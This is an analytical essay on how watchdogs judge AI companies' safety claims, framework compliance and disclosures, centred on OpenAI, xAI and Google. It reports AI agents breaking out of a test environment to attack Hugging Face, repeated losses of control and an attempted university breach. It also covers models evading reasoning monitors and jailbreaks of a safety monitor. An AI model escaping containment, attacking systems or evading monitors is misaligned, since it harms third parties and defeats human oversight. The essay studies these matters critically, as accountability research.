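Some researchers and watchdog groups check companies' individual statements, because a grade or percentage combines dozens of judgments and can't show whether any one statement is true. They ask whether the evidence in a company's report supports its conclusion about safety, or whether the company did what it had promised. A company can do well on one question and badly on the other. For example, it might run every test it promised in its framework and then draw a conclusion that the results don't justify.

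### From a test result to a safety claim

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, or because safeguards will prevent harm even if it has them. Until about May 2025, the leading developers said their models lacked such capabilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, argued that year that the developers' evaluation reports mostly didn't support this claim, especially for biology. He said the models often seemed to perform well on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the companies didn't explain why they still concluded from the results that a model was safe.

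The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) illustrate the problem. GPT-5.3-Codex is a model for writing software. One of the tests, ProtocolQA, has 108 questions about seriously flawed versions of common laboratory procedures. The model reads what happened when someone followed the flawed procedure and has to explain how to fix it.

| Step | ProtocolQA |
|---|---|
| Test result | Every model OpenAI tested scored below the experts |
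| Human comparison | 19 scientists with PhDs and over a year of laboratory experience; their median score was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54% |
| Threshold | High: the model meaningfully helps novices create known biological or chemical threats |
| Conclusion | OpenAI treats the model as High |

The first two rows alone don't rule out that the model is dangerous, because the threshold concerns novices. An adviser who knows less than a typical PhD scientist can still be very useful to someone with little training.

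But on another test, which had 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, every model beat the median expert, who scored 22.1%. OpenAI treats the model as High, as it did with the other GPT-5 models, so it doesn't have to choose between the two results. A company that wanted to claim the model was not High could have cited ProtocolQA, but it would have needed to explain why that test outweighed the virology one.

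OpenAI claims that GPT-5.3-Codex does not have a dangerous level of capability in AI self-improvement, which it calls High and defines as performing like a capable mid-career research engineer. In one test, the model has to reproduce changes that engineers made to OpenAI's code. In another, it has to diagnose 20 problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day. OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as its predecessors on the first test and slightly worse on the second, and says these results rule out High capability. In discussing the results, OpenAI doesn't state what score would have counted as High or how an individual engineer would have done.

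Its reasoning on cybersecurity is easier to follow. OpenAI uses three hacking tests and says a model can't be High unless it passes all of them, though passing doesn't prove that it is. An earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High. Readers can see which result changed the conclusion, even if they disagree with the rule.

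STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in August 2025, addresses this problem for chemical and biological tests. Developers that follow it report what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results informed their decisions. Outsiders can use the standard to judge whether a report gives enough detail to assess its tests. The reasoning in a report that meets the standard could still be wrong.

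### When the claim rests on safeguards

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. Their safety claims now depended on stopping people from misusing the models and from stealing the weights. Stein-Perlman examined the companies' claims about both.

| Company | Evidence on preventing misuse | Claim about protecting the weights |
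|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A reasonable plan and decent evidence | Protected against most attackers, including organised cybercriminals, but not against many insiders |
| OpenAI | A reasonable plan and decent evidence | Risks "sufficiently minimized", without naming the attackers it has in mind |
| Google DeepMind | Almost no information about its safeguards | Meets the second of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND |
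| xAI | Says it has "filters", without explaining what they are | Secure against motivated thieves who don't work for a state |

Stein-Perlman found Google DeepMind's security claim fully credible and xAI's very implausible. But Google DeepMind's claim was credible partly because it was modest, and he thought current models needed at least the third level. A company can therefore have good evidence for its claim and still have inadequate protection, and a more reassuring claim from another company may have no evidence behind it.

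Some of his criticism went beyond the published record. He noted that Anthropic had excluded many insiders from its security standard just before it had to meet that standard, and presumed it couldn't have met the old one. The record shows when Anthropic made the change but doesn't establish its reason for doing so.

A claim about safeguards can be hard to judge even when a company publishes a lot, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI concluded that its protections sufficiently minimised the risk of cyberattacks. One of these protections is an automated monitor that blocks dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI paid particular attention to universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past the monitor on many different harmful requests. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for them and found six that worked on every example and 14 that worked on most.

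That is about 230 hours for each complete jailbreak, which supports OpenAI's argument that they are hard to find. But the UK AI Security Institute found one in about ten hours, and its method worked on 77.8% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI also found that skilled teams succeeded faster than less skilled ones. Jailbreaks therefore seem hard for most people to find, but the serious attacks in OpenAI's own risk analysis are sustained campaigns by sophisticated groups.

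In support of its conclusion, OpenAI also says it can detect and ban people who get past the monitor, and that it expects to find and fix jailbreaks that become public. The testers also used earlier versions of the model and attacked only this one layer of protection. The system card summarises a confidential internal report, and an outsider would need more than that summary to decide whether the other layers make up for this one's weaknesses.

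### Turning pledges into questions

Early pledges and guidelines rarely specified what would count as meeting them, so researchers had to decide that themselves. In October 2023, shortly before hosting an international AI safety summit, the British government published 42 best practices for AI developers. Six companies published their safety policies the same day, at the government's request.

In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues describe how a group of 15 researchers, including Stein-Perlman, scored companies against the government's practices. A company got two points for each practice it met, one if it "maybe" met it and none if it failed. At least two people checked every score. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

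Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues write that no company met more than 82% of the practices, which is misleading because the 82% is a share of points. Anthropic scored 69 of the 84 available points, which it could have reached by clearly meeting only 27 of the 42 practices (64%), for two points each, and "maybe" meeting the other 15, for one point each.

None of the six companies met the government's recommendations to invite outsiders to examine their training data and other inputs, or to prepare to withdraw a model quickly in a worst case. All six met the recommendation to conduct research to advance AI safety, which the reviewers thought might mean that the government had worded it too broadly. The review measured how far the companies' policies fell short of government advice they hadn't promised to follow, so it didn't find broken promises.

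Sixteen companies had signed the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using a method inspired by the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For example, it splits the promise to protect unreleased model weights into whether a company describes its cybersecurity practices for weights, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it.

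The researchers scored companies on their White House commitments using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI later got only 35 out of 100 on the transparency index, which was much more demanding than the White House commitments. Under the commitments, a company could earn points for supporting education or advancing safety research.

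Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged just over 50%.

The eleven companies' zeros mean that Wang and colleagues found no sufficient public evidence, not that the companies left their models unprotected. Companies had promised to secure their model weights but not to publish how, and publishing some details could help a thief. Some signatories develop few models of their own, so the commitment barely applies to their business. The low average is stronger evidence that nobody can check the promise than that companies broke it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count, and that companies publish a progress report, for instance after six months.

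A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed anything. A company that already paid people to report security flaws could earn points for continuing to do so.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog founded by Tyler Johnston, tracks the promises that companies made in Seoul, including the promise to publish their frameworks by February 2025. In a press release that month, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the commitment. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive models. The ratings in its Seoul Commitment Tracker combine a fact, whether the company published a policy on time, with a judgment about whether the policy is good enough.

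### Breaches that anyone can see

Researchers can easily see when a safety document is missing, but may find it harder to identify which promise this breaks. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card or safety test results, and published the card only the following month. xAI never signed the White House commitments, which include public reporting on safety tests. It signed the Seoul commitments, but they called for transparency in general and didn't mention model cards.

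Two other cases involving xAI are clearer. In the article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher, a vice-president of the Midas Project, writes that xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a more complete version in August, six months after the Seoul deadline.

In the August version, xAI said it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts on its own, as coding agents do. xAI and Gallagher disagree about which models the limit covers, but both can compare the score with the limit, and few promises by AI companies are precise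 enough to check this way.

Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but it sets no numerical threshold. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

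When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that the ones for Gemini 3 Pro still applied. It later said that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. Her suspicion is reasonable, but the performance jump doesn't prove it. If Google did run the extra tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model without giving the public any way to know.

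### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the case could become the first test of the law. The accusation depends on four premises:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment once a model reached High in cybersecurity.
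- GPT-5.3-Codex met that condition.
- OpenAI didn't have the safeguards in place.
- Failing to follow the framework was therefore unlawful.

The requirement covers OpenAI's internal use of its models. A model that is good at hacking might be able to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research there. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the requirement's wording was "ambiguous" and could imply that any model with a High cyber rating needed these safeguards before internal use. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods.

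Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected this explanation. He wrote that OpenAI seemed to be calling the criteria ambiguous instead of updating its plan before release or admitting that it hadn't followed the plan. "It doesn't look ambiguous to me," he added, in a post that Nolan quotes. According to Gallagher, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler also concluded that the wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have fixed any ambiguity before releasing the model.

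Anyone can compare these interpretations with the framework. OpenAI's critics have the better case on the wording, because OpenAI conceded that its text could be read their way and promised to make the autonomy condition more explicit. Outsiders can't check what OpenAI meant when it wrote the rule, so the framework is of little use to them if its meaning depends on OpenAI's intent.

Whether the model met the condition depends on which reading is right. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had practically confirmed that it did. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". The system card is more cautious. It says that OpenAI was treating the model as High because it couldn't rule that out, and that this decision activated the associated safeguards.

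Under OpenAI's interpretation, the model's autonomy also matters, but the evidence about its autonomy is much weaker. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", based on indirect tests and internal experts' judgment. But OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it has no robust tests or thresholds for this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

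In the same system card, OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The card also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the model still producing new results after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks. Neither observation proves that the model had the kind of autonomy OpenAI had in mind, but without a threshold, nobody can say how much autonomy would be enough.

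OpenAI also handled the two uncertainties differently. It couldn't rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it applied the misuse safeguards as a precaution. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but it concluded that the extra safeguards weren't required.

OpenAI came close to conceding that the safeguards were missing. It was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only asynchronously, so the system might not catch harmful behaviour in time to stop it. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring didn't protect against harm in a way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment. It could have had other protections that it didn't publish, but in its reported replies it argued that the safeguards were unnecessary and didn't claim to have them.

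The legal premise is the hardest to judge from documents. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, but a court might have to decide how to treat an ambiguous promise and whether the company's own interpretation carries any weight. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and California's attorney general wouldn't say whether there was an investigation.

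Safeguards came into question again in July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment in large-scale internal use. The incident made the missing safeguards look more important, but it happened later, so it can't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex met the condition in February.

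### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project made a new accusation about a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May 2026 and designated as its official framework under SB 53. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the document commits OpenAI to assessing each new model in four risk categories and assigning it a tier from one to three in each. The Midas Project said OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, and alleged at least three violations of the law in 2026.

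OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

Anyone can check whether the system cards contain risk tiers, and Forlini found none. It is less clear whether OpenAI promised to publish them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which gives it discretion, and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when it launches a model. The Midas Project can reasonably argue that those details should include the resulting tier, but OpenAI never expressly promises this.

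The framework doesn't define tiers for all four categories either.

| Risk category | Tiers in the new framework | Closest equivalent in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | High resembles tier 2, and Critical resembles tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | High resembles tier 2 for biological and chemical threats |
| Harmful manipulation | None; OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" | None |
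| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | AI self-improvement covers part of it |

Readers can mostly work out the missing tier for cyberattacks, because OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, which corresponds closely to tier 3. The omission matters most for loss of control, where the Preparedness Framework has no full equivalent, so readers can't infer the tier from other ratings.

OpenAI's published evidence gives readers good reason to ask whether Astra belongs in tier 2 for loss of control, but not enough to answer the question. A model in that tier can reliably avoid detection in a variety of tests, including by evading systems that monitor its written reasoning. The tier also depends on how well the model does complex work. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI says that Astra-class models "could evade" reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when researchers instructed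 them to try, which is a weaker claim than reliable evasion. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions.

The Midas Project's argument about safeguards is weaker because OpenAI's framework doesn't assign particular protections to particular tiers. OpenAI commits only to "appropriate" safety measures that reduce risk to acceptable levels. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report on the dispute, describes the group's claim that without a tier, outsiders can't tell whether Astra has the protections the framework requires for its level of risk. If OpenAI published the tier, readers would know how dangerous it thinks the model is, but they still couldn't tell which safeguards the framework requires.

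This is a serious weakness in the framework, and OpenAI isn't the only company that promises less in its legal document than in its voluntary one. Gallagher makes the same criticism of Anthropic, which wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's newer framework also has no rule linking a cyber tier to safeguards against misalignment. If OpenAI now released another model like GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards, the Midas Project would find it harder to argue that the company had broken the law.

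Documents also can't show whether OpenAI assigned the tiers internally. Under the framework, the company reviews them before accepting any remaining risk. If OpenAI did this for Astra and kept the results private, the dispute is only about what it had to publish. If it didn't, it skipped part of its own process, which would be a more serious breach. In the statements Forlini quotes, OpenAI doesn't say which happened.

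The February accusation is the stronger of the two. OpenAI's statements support the Midas Project's claims about the wording of the promise and the missing safeguards, but the model's autonomy and the law remain in dispute. The September accusation concerned a clear omission but an unclear promise. Both accusations relied heavily on OpenAI's disclosures, and the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case in February if OpenAI hadn't admitted in the system card that its monitoring was inadequate.

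## What raters cannot see when companies choose what to publish

Raters trying to learn what companies do must rely mostly on what those companies choose to publish. If another company had the same monitoring weakness as OpenAI but had left it out of its system card, it would probably have escaped the Midas Project's accusation, and a rater might have given it a better mark.

### Two explanations for every score

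Harrow, an invented company, tests its models carefully, watches them closely and investigates anything odd. Tilling, also invented, runs a few quick tests and rarely reads its logs. Either could publish long, specific documents about its precautions, or a few vague pages.

| | Detailed documents describing strong precautions | Thin, vague documents |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow (careful) | High score, deserved | Low score, too harsh |
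| Tilling (careless) | High score, too generous | Low score, deserved |

A rater who has only a company's documents can judge how much it discloses, but not how good its safety practices are. A low score may be due to poor practice or just poor disclosure, and a high score may be due to good practice or just good writing. A company can look better than it is without lying about its tests, by promising procedures that it later ignores or publishing only the results that went well.

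Scores are still informative if careful companies are more likely than careless ones to publish detailed documents. Suppose 50 of 100 companies are careful, and 80% of the careful ones and 40% of the careless ones publish detailed documents. Then 40 careful and 20 careless companies get high scores, so a company with a high score has a 67% chance of being careful, and one with a low score has a 25% chance. But if 80% of the careless companies also learned to write detailed documents, a company with a high score would have a 50% chance of being careful, the same as a company picked at random.

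Nobody knows the real percentages for AI companies, and ratings could change them. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputations.

Both main raters acknowledge the problem. The Future of Life Institute writes that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy, and that it "must assume official reports are truthful". It chose its indicators with this in mind. For example, it doesn't grade companies on their spending to protect model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Stelling and colleagues write that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a framework understates or overstates a company's precautions.

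Their example of poor follow-through is xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card, which they say broke a commitment in xAI's framework to share evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the specific thresholds for cyber capabilities in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published the month after the model's release, omitted the draft's capability thresholds. Outsiders could notice this only because xAI had published the draft.

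### Why silence should reveal bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument that would solve part of the problem. In their model, a seller knows how good a product is and can prove it, and may stay silent but can't lie. Buyers assume that a seller with good news would share it, so they treat silence as bad news. This gives every seller except the worst a reason to disclose.

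For example, suppose four companies have safeguards that block 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of attacks. Customers know these four figures but not which company each belongs to, so they expect a company that withholds its figure to match the average of all the companies withholding theirs.

1. If all four are silent, customers expect 60% from each. The companies at 90% and 70% gain by publishing.
2. The two that are still silent average 40%, so the company at 50% gains by publishing too.
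3. Only one company is still silent, and customers can work out that its figure is 30%.

Customers learn all four figures without anyone forcing the companies to publish them. If AI disclosure worked this way, raters could treat every unanswered question as the worst possible answer and usually be right. But the argument depends on several conditions that AI disclosures often don't meet.

If companies can't prove what they say, the company at 30% can claim 90%, and an honest company has no way to stand out. Anyone can check whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy or released a model's weights, but outsiders can't check most claims about what happens inside a company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company assured the public that it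 ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on this allegation. Whether or not it is true, a rater reading OpenAI's assurances at the time couldn't have tested them.

Readers also need to know whether a company has anything to disclose. If it doesn't mention a test, the result may have been alarming, or nobody may have run the test. The Future of Life Institute enters "Not Mentioned" on its evidence sheets in either case. According to its sheet for the Chinese developer Z.ai, the company released the same version of its GLM-5 model that had gone through a final round of safety evaluations, but gave no details of those evaluations. Z.ai seems to have results, but readers can't tell whether they are worrying, reassuring or trivial.

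Disclosure must do companies little harm, or some will stay silent. Suppose that publishing hurts each of the four companies as much as losing 15 percentage points would, because the details help attackers or rivals. The companies at 90% and 70% still publish. The company at 50% would end up with the equivalent of 35% if it published. If it stays silent alongside the company at 30%, customers expect 40% from each, so both stay silent and customers can't tell which is which.

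AI companies face similar risks when they disclose information, since details of their security can help thieves and candid statements can create legal risks. California based its lawsuit against OpenAI partly on the company's own disclosures, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), and lawyers at other AI companies are probably aware of this.

Finally, the audience must penalize companies for not disclosing. Raters sometimes do this, as when the Future of Life Institute's panel gave DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades on risk assessment. But the Foundation Model Transparency Index did not score the ten companies that declined to take part. Some of the institute's reviewers also gave credit to companies that disclose very little about their governance because there were no reports of retaliation against their staff, which treats a lack of information as a mildly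 good sign.

A company's silence is therefore the strongest evidence of a problem when the missing information would be easy to check and disclose. If a large developer has not published a safety framework, readers can reasonably assume the worst. Silence is weak evidence about security and internal incidents, because even a careful developer may have good reasons to say little about them.

### Asking companies to fill the gaps

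The Future of Life Institute surveys companies about matters they tend not to publish. It emailed the latest survey on April 20, 2026. The institute describes it as having 35 questions, but the printed form has 34: 16 on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release, three on companies' internal use of their models, and nine on safety practices and teams. Companies may skip questions, and the institute publishes the answers after grading.

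Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai responded to the 2026 survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't, although xAI had responded to the previous one. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies responded to that survey too. At least one of the 2026 respondents must therefore not have responded to the previous survey.

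The four companies that didn't answer the survey include all three that failed the Index overall. This is what Grossman and Milgrom would expect if weak companies have the most to hide. But not answering also lowers a company's score, because reviewers have less evidence and one indicator is whether the company responded. The effect isn't necessarily large. Z.ai responded and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud didn't and scored 0.87.

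Some of the answers were unflattering. OpenAI said that outside safety tests of its model had finished only after the model was widely used inside the company. It said it was still implementing its safety framework, whereas Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its own. OpenAI also said it had no written policy requiring it to notify outside authorities if tests showed that a model posed an unacceptable risk. Z.ai said it had commissioned no independent testing before release.

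Companies do reveal some bad news when asked, but they may be criticised for it. After OpenAI answered a question about outside tests, the institute criticised it for completing them late. Most of the other respondents left that question blank, so they gave no answer to criticise.

The answers are also self-reported, and multiple-choice answers can leave out important qualifications. One question is whether a company released the same version of its model that had gone through the final round of safety evaluations. Google DeepMind chose the option that it had changed the model afterwards but documented all the changes. In a comment, it said that the changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro were very minor and that the model card didn't mention them. It pointed to a fuller report on Gemini 3 Pro, which it considered its last new flagship model. The institute's evidence sheet repeats the multiple-choice answer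 without the comment. Reviewers also received the full survey, but someone who read only the sheet would think that Google had documented the changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### The attack that followed the summer grades

The Future of Life Institute published its Summer 2026 grades on July 7 and wrote that OpenAI now led the industry in risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with various outside testers. From July 11 to 13, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents allegedly took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

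The timing was embarrassing for the institute, but the attack doesn't by itself show that the grade was wrong, for several reasons:

- **The lead was small.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment, so OpenAI can only have led in the unpublished domain scores.
- **The grade concerned a different model.** Reviewers assessed GPT-5.5. The models in the July test were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, as City & State PA (2026) reported.
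- **The domain doesn't cover containment.** It measures how well companies test their models for dangerous abilities, not how securely they run those tests. Monitoring and control of models inside a company fall under existential safety, where OpenAI got a D+.
- **Testing creates opportunities for accidents.** A company that gives powerful models difficult hacking tasks is more likely to have this kind of accident than one that never tests for hacking.
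- **Competitors had similar problems.** NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. The attack therefore doesn't show that either company should have ranked above OpenAI.

The attack shows that a good rank for risk assessment is poor evidence that a company has its models under control. The institute limited its indicator on dangerous capability tests to public releases because companies disclose too little about internal use. The indicator therefore did not cover internal use, where the attack began.

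Raters could have known about some of OpenAI's weaknesses by June 3, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. The company had told the institute about its late outside testing. It had also acknowledged in the survey that a model with strong hacking abilities could be a danger inside the company, and said it was therefore speeding up its work on safeguards.

It also described a system that monitored "all standard internal coding agent deployments". After the attack, OpenAI admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR. The two statements could both be true if the July test didn't count as a standard deployment. To suspect such a gap in June, a reader would have had to ask which deployments the word "standard" excluded.

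The institute noticed part of the problem. It advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before a model was widely used within the company. Reading the recommendations would have prepared someone better for what happened in July than looking only at the grades.

### Incidents that raters couldn't have counted

State officials say in KANW's *New Mexico attorney general and state lawmaker announce push* that an OpenAI system tried to breach the University of New Mexico's digital library in May 2026. The university and the state's justice department learned of it four months later, from a *New York Times* article. Until then, raters had no way of knowing about the incident, and the Future of Life Institute couldn't have included it in its indicator on safety incidents, which covers only publicly reported ones.

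It is unclear from the officials' account whether OpenAI knew about the attempt in May. Companies don't always know about such incidents. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents in July only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

The problem is harder than the example of Harrow and Tilling suggested, because incident counts can mislead raters even when both companies tell the truth. Tilling rarely reads its logs, so it could report no incidents, while Harrow investigates anything odd and might report a dozen. A rater who counted incidents would wrongly rank Tilling above Harrow.

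The same difficulty affects the largest figure to emerge so far. California says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and without dates nobody can say how many took place before June 3.

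The figure is strong evidence that the public record was incomplete, but it does little to show that OpenAI is more dangerous than its competitors, because there is no comparable count for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. OpenAI argues that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. A rater that deducted points for 80 incidents at OpenAI and none elsewhere would partly be penalising OpenAI for having been investigated.

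Late disclosure distorts comparisons too. According to Reuters, AI companies have often disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it said it would lean towards transparency even when unsure whether an incident was significant. OpenAI will appear to have the worst record if it keeps that promise and its competitors don't make a similar one.

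### What other sources can reveal

Raters could learn more from people who have seen inside a company or have the power to demand its records.

| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and leaks | Promises that a company isn't keeping | Rarely confirm that a company is careful |
| Outside testing | What a model can do and how well its safeguards work | Shows little about how the company handles the model internally |
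| Embedded evaluators | Daily practice, including how the company runs its own tests | The company usually decides whom to admit and on what terms |
| Mandatory audits | Whether a company follows its own rules | A company can comply easily if its rules are weak |
| Subpoenas | Records that a company wants to keep private | Usually arrive after something has gone wrong |

**Whistleblowers and leaks** are most useful for exposing a company like Tilling that behaves badly despite its well-written documents. They reveal less about a careful company with thin documents, because staff have little reason to leak that a test went properly. Employees may also be able to tell a regulator things that they can't tell a rater. OpenAI said in its survey response that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures but make exceptions for reports to regulators and within the company. California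 accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

Outside testers produce evidence that the company didn't write. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given some testers versions of its model trained without the usual refusals, and access to the model's written reasoning when they needed it. Such access allows much more thorough testing than the public could do.

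Companies control much of what testers can publish. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before a model's release. OpenAI also has the final say over what appears in its system cards, as Google DeepMind does over its model cards. Neither company necessarily distorts the results, and OpenAI notes that METR published one of its reports after a company review and wrote that the review hadn't changed its conclusions. But a reader who sees no worrying findings in a system card can't be sure that testers had none.

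**Embedded evaluators** are outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period, with continuing access to its staff and systems. The METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system did something close to this. OpenAI also has a pilot arrangement with METR for regular, longer-term assessments of the risks of automated AI research and loss of control. METR didn't test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it prioritized the pilot and partly because it lacked capacity. The pilot could give METR a better view of the company over time than a test of one model would.

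Before the July test, an embedded evaluator could have asked who would be watching the agents and how quickly those people could stop the agents. A system card can't provide this information about a test that hasn't happened yet. But raters would benefit only if the evaluator could publish the answers, or at least report that the company had refused to answer.

Mandatory audits are the most direct way to address the gap between what companies write and what they do. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 should be able to check whether a company carried out the procedures in its framework. Stelling and colleagues argue that audits can hold a company accountable even if its public commitments aren't firm, and SaferAI gives companies credit for audits on some criteria. Audits would also help Harrow, because an auditor could confirm good practices that the company had described badly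 or not at all.

If Tilling wrote a framework that required almost nothing, it could pass a compliance audit every year. Federal legislators are debating a bill that, according to Reuters, would instead require developers to submit their most powerful models for independent security audits. Those audits could look for weaknesses even if the developer's framework didn't mention them.

Subpoenas don't depend on a company's goodwill, but they can still produce little information. California says in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and has published a detailed technical report on the attack and a separate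 independent report. Investigators also don't normally publish what they obtain. The public learned that OpenAI had reported more than 80 cases because California decided to sue.

Raters could learn more from a company's silence if the law required it to report incidents. After learning about the attempted breach at the university, New Mexico's attorney general and a state legislator proposed a bill that would require large AI companies to report a loss of control to the state within 24 hours, with penalties for those that don't. A company that filed no reports would have had no incidents, missed the ones it had or broken the law. Raters would still need the state to publish the reports, or at least a count for each company.

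The New Mexico proposal also covers incidents that a developer fails to notice. It would require the owners of data centres in the state to report "anomalous" use by the AI companies that rent their computers, so these reports wouldn't depend on a developer's honesty or attention. But an owner may see only how much computing power a customer is using, and an escaped agent's activity could look much like ordinary heavy use.

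## Who pays the raters, and whose cooperation they need

Raters have interests of their own that could bias a comparison even if every company disclosed everything. A rater may depend on money from the companies it rates, need their cooperation to do its work, or campaign for policies they oppose. It may also have helped write a document that it later scores. A group can have financial, organisational or intellectual independence without having the other two.

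### Who funds the grades

The Future of Life Institute says on its *Finances* page that it accepts no donations from large technology companies or from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, such as Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which the institute grades under the name xAI. It also refuses government money.

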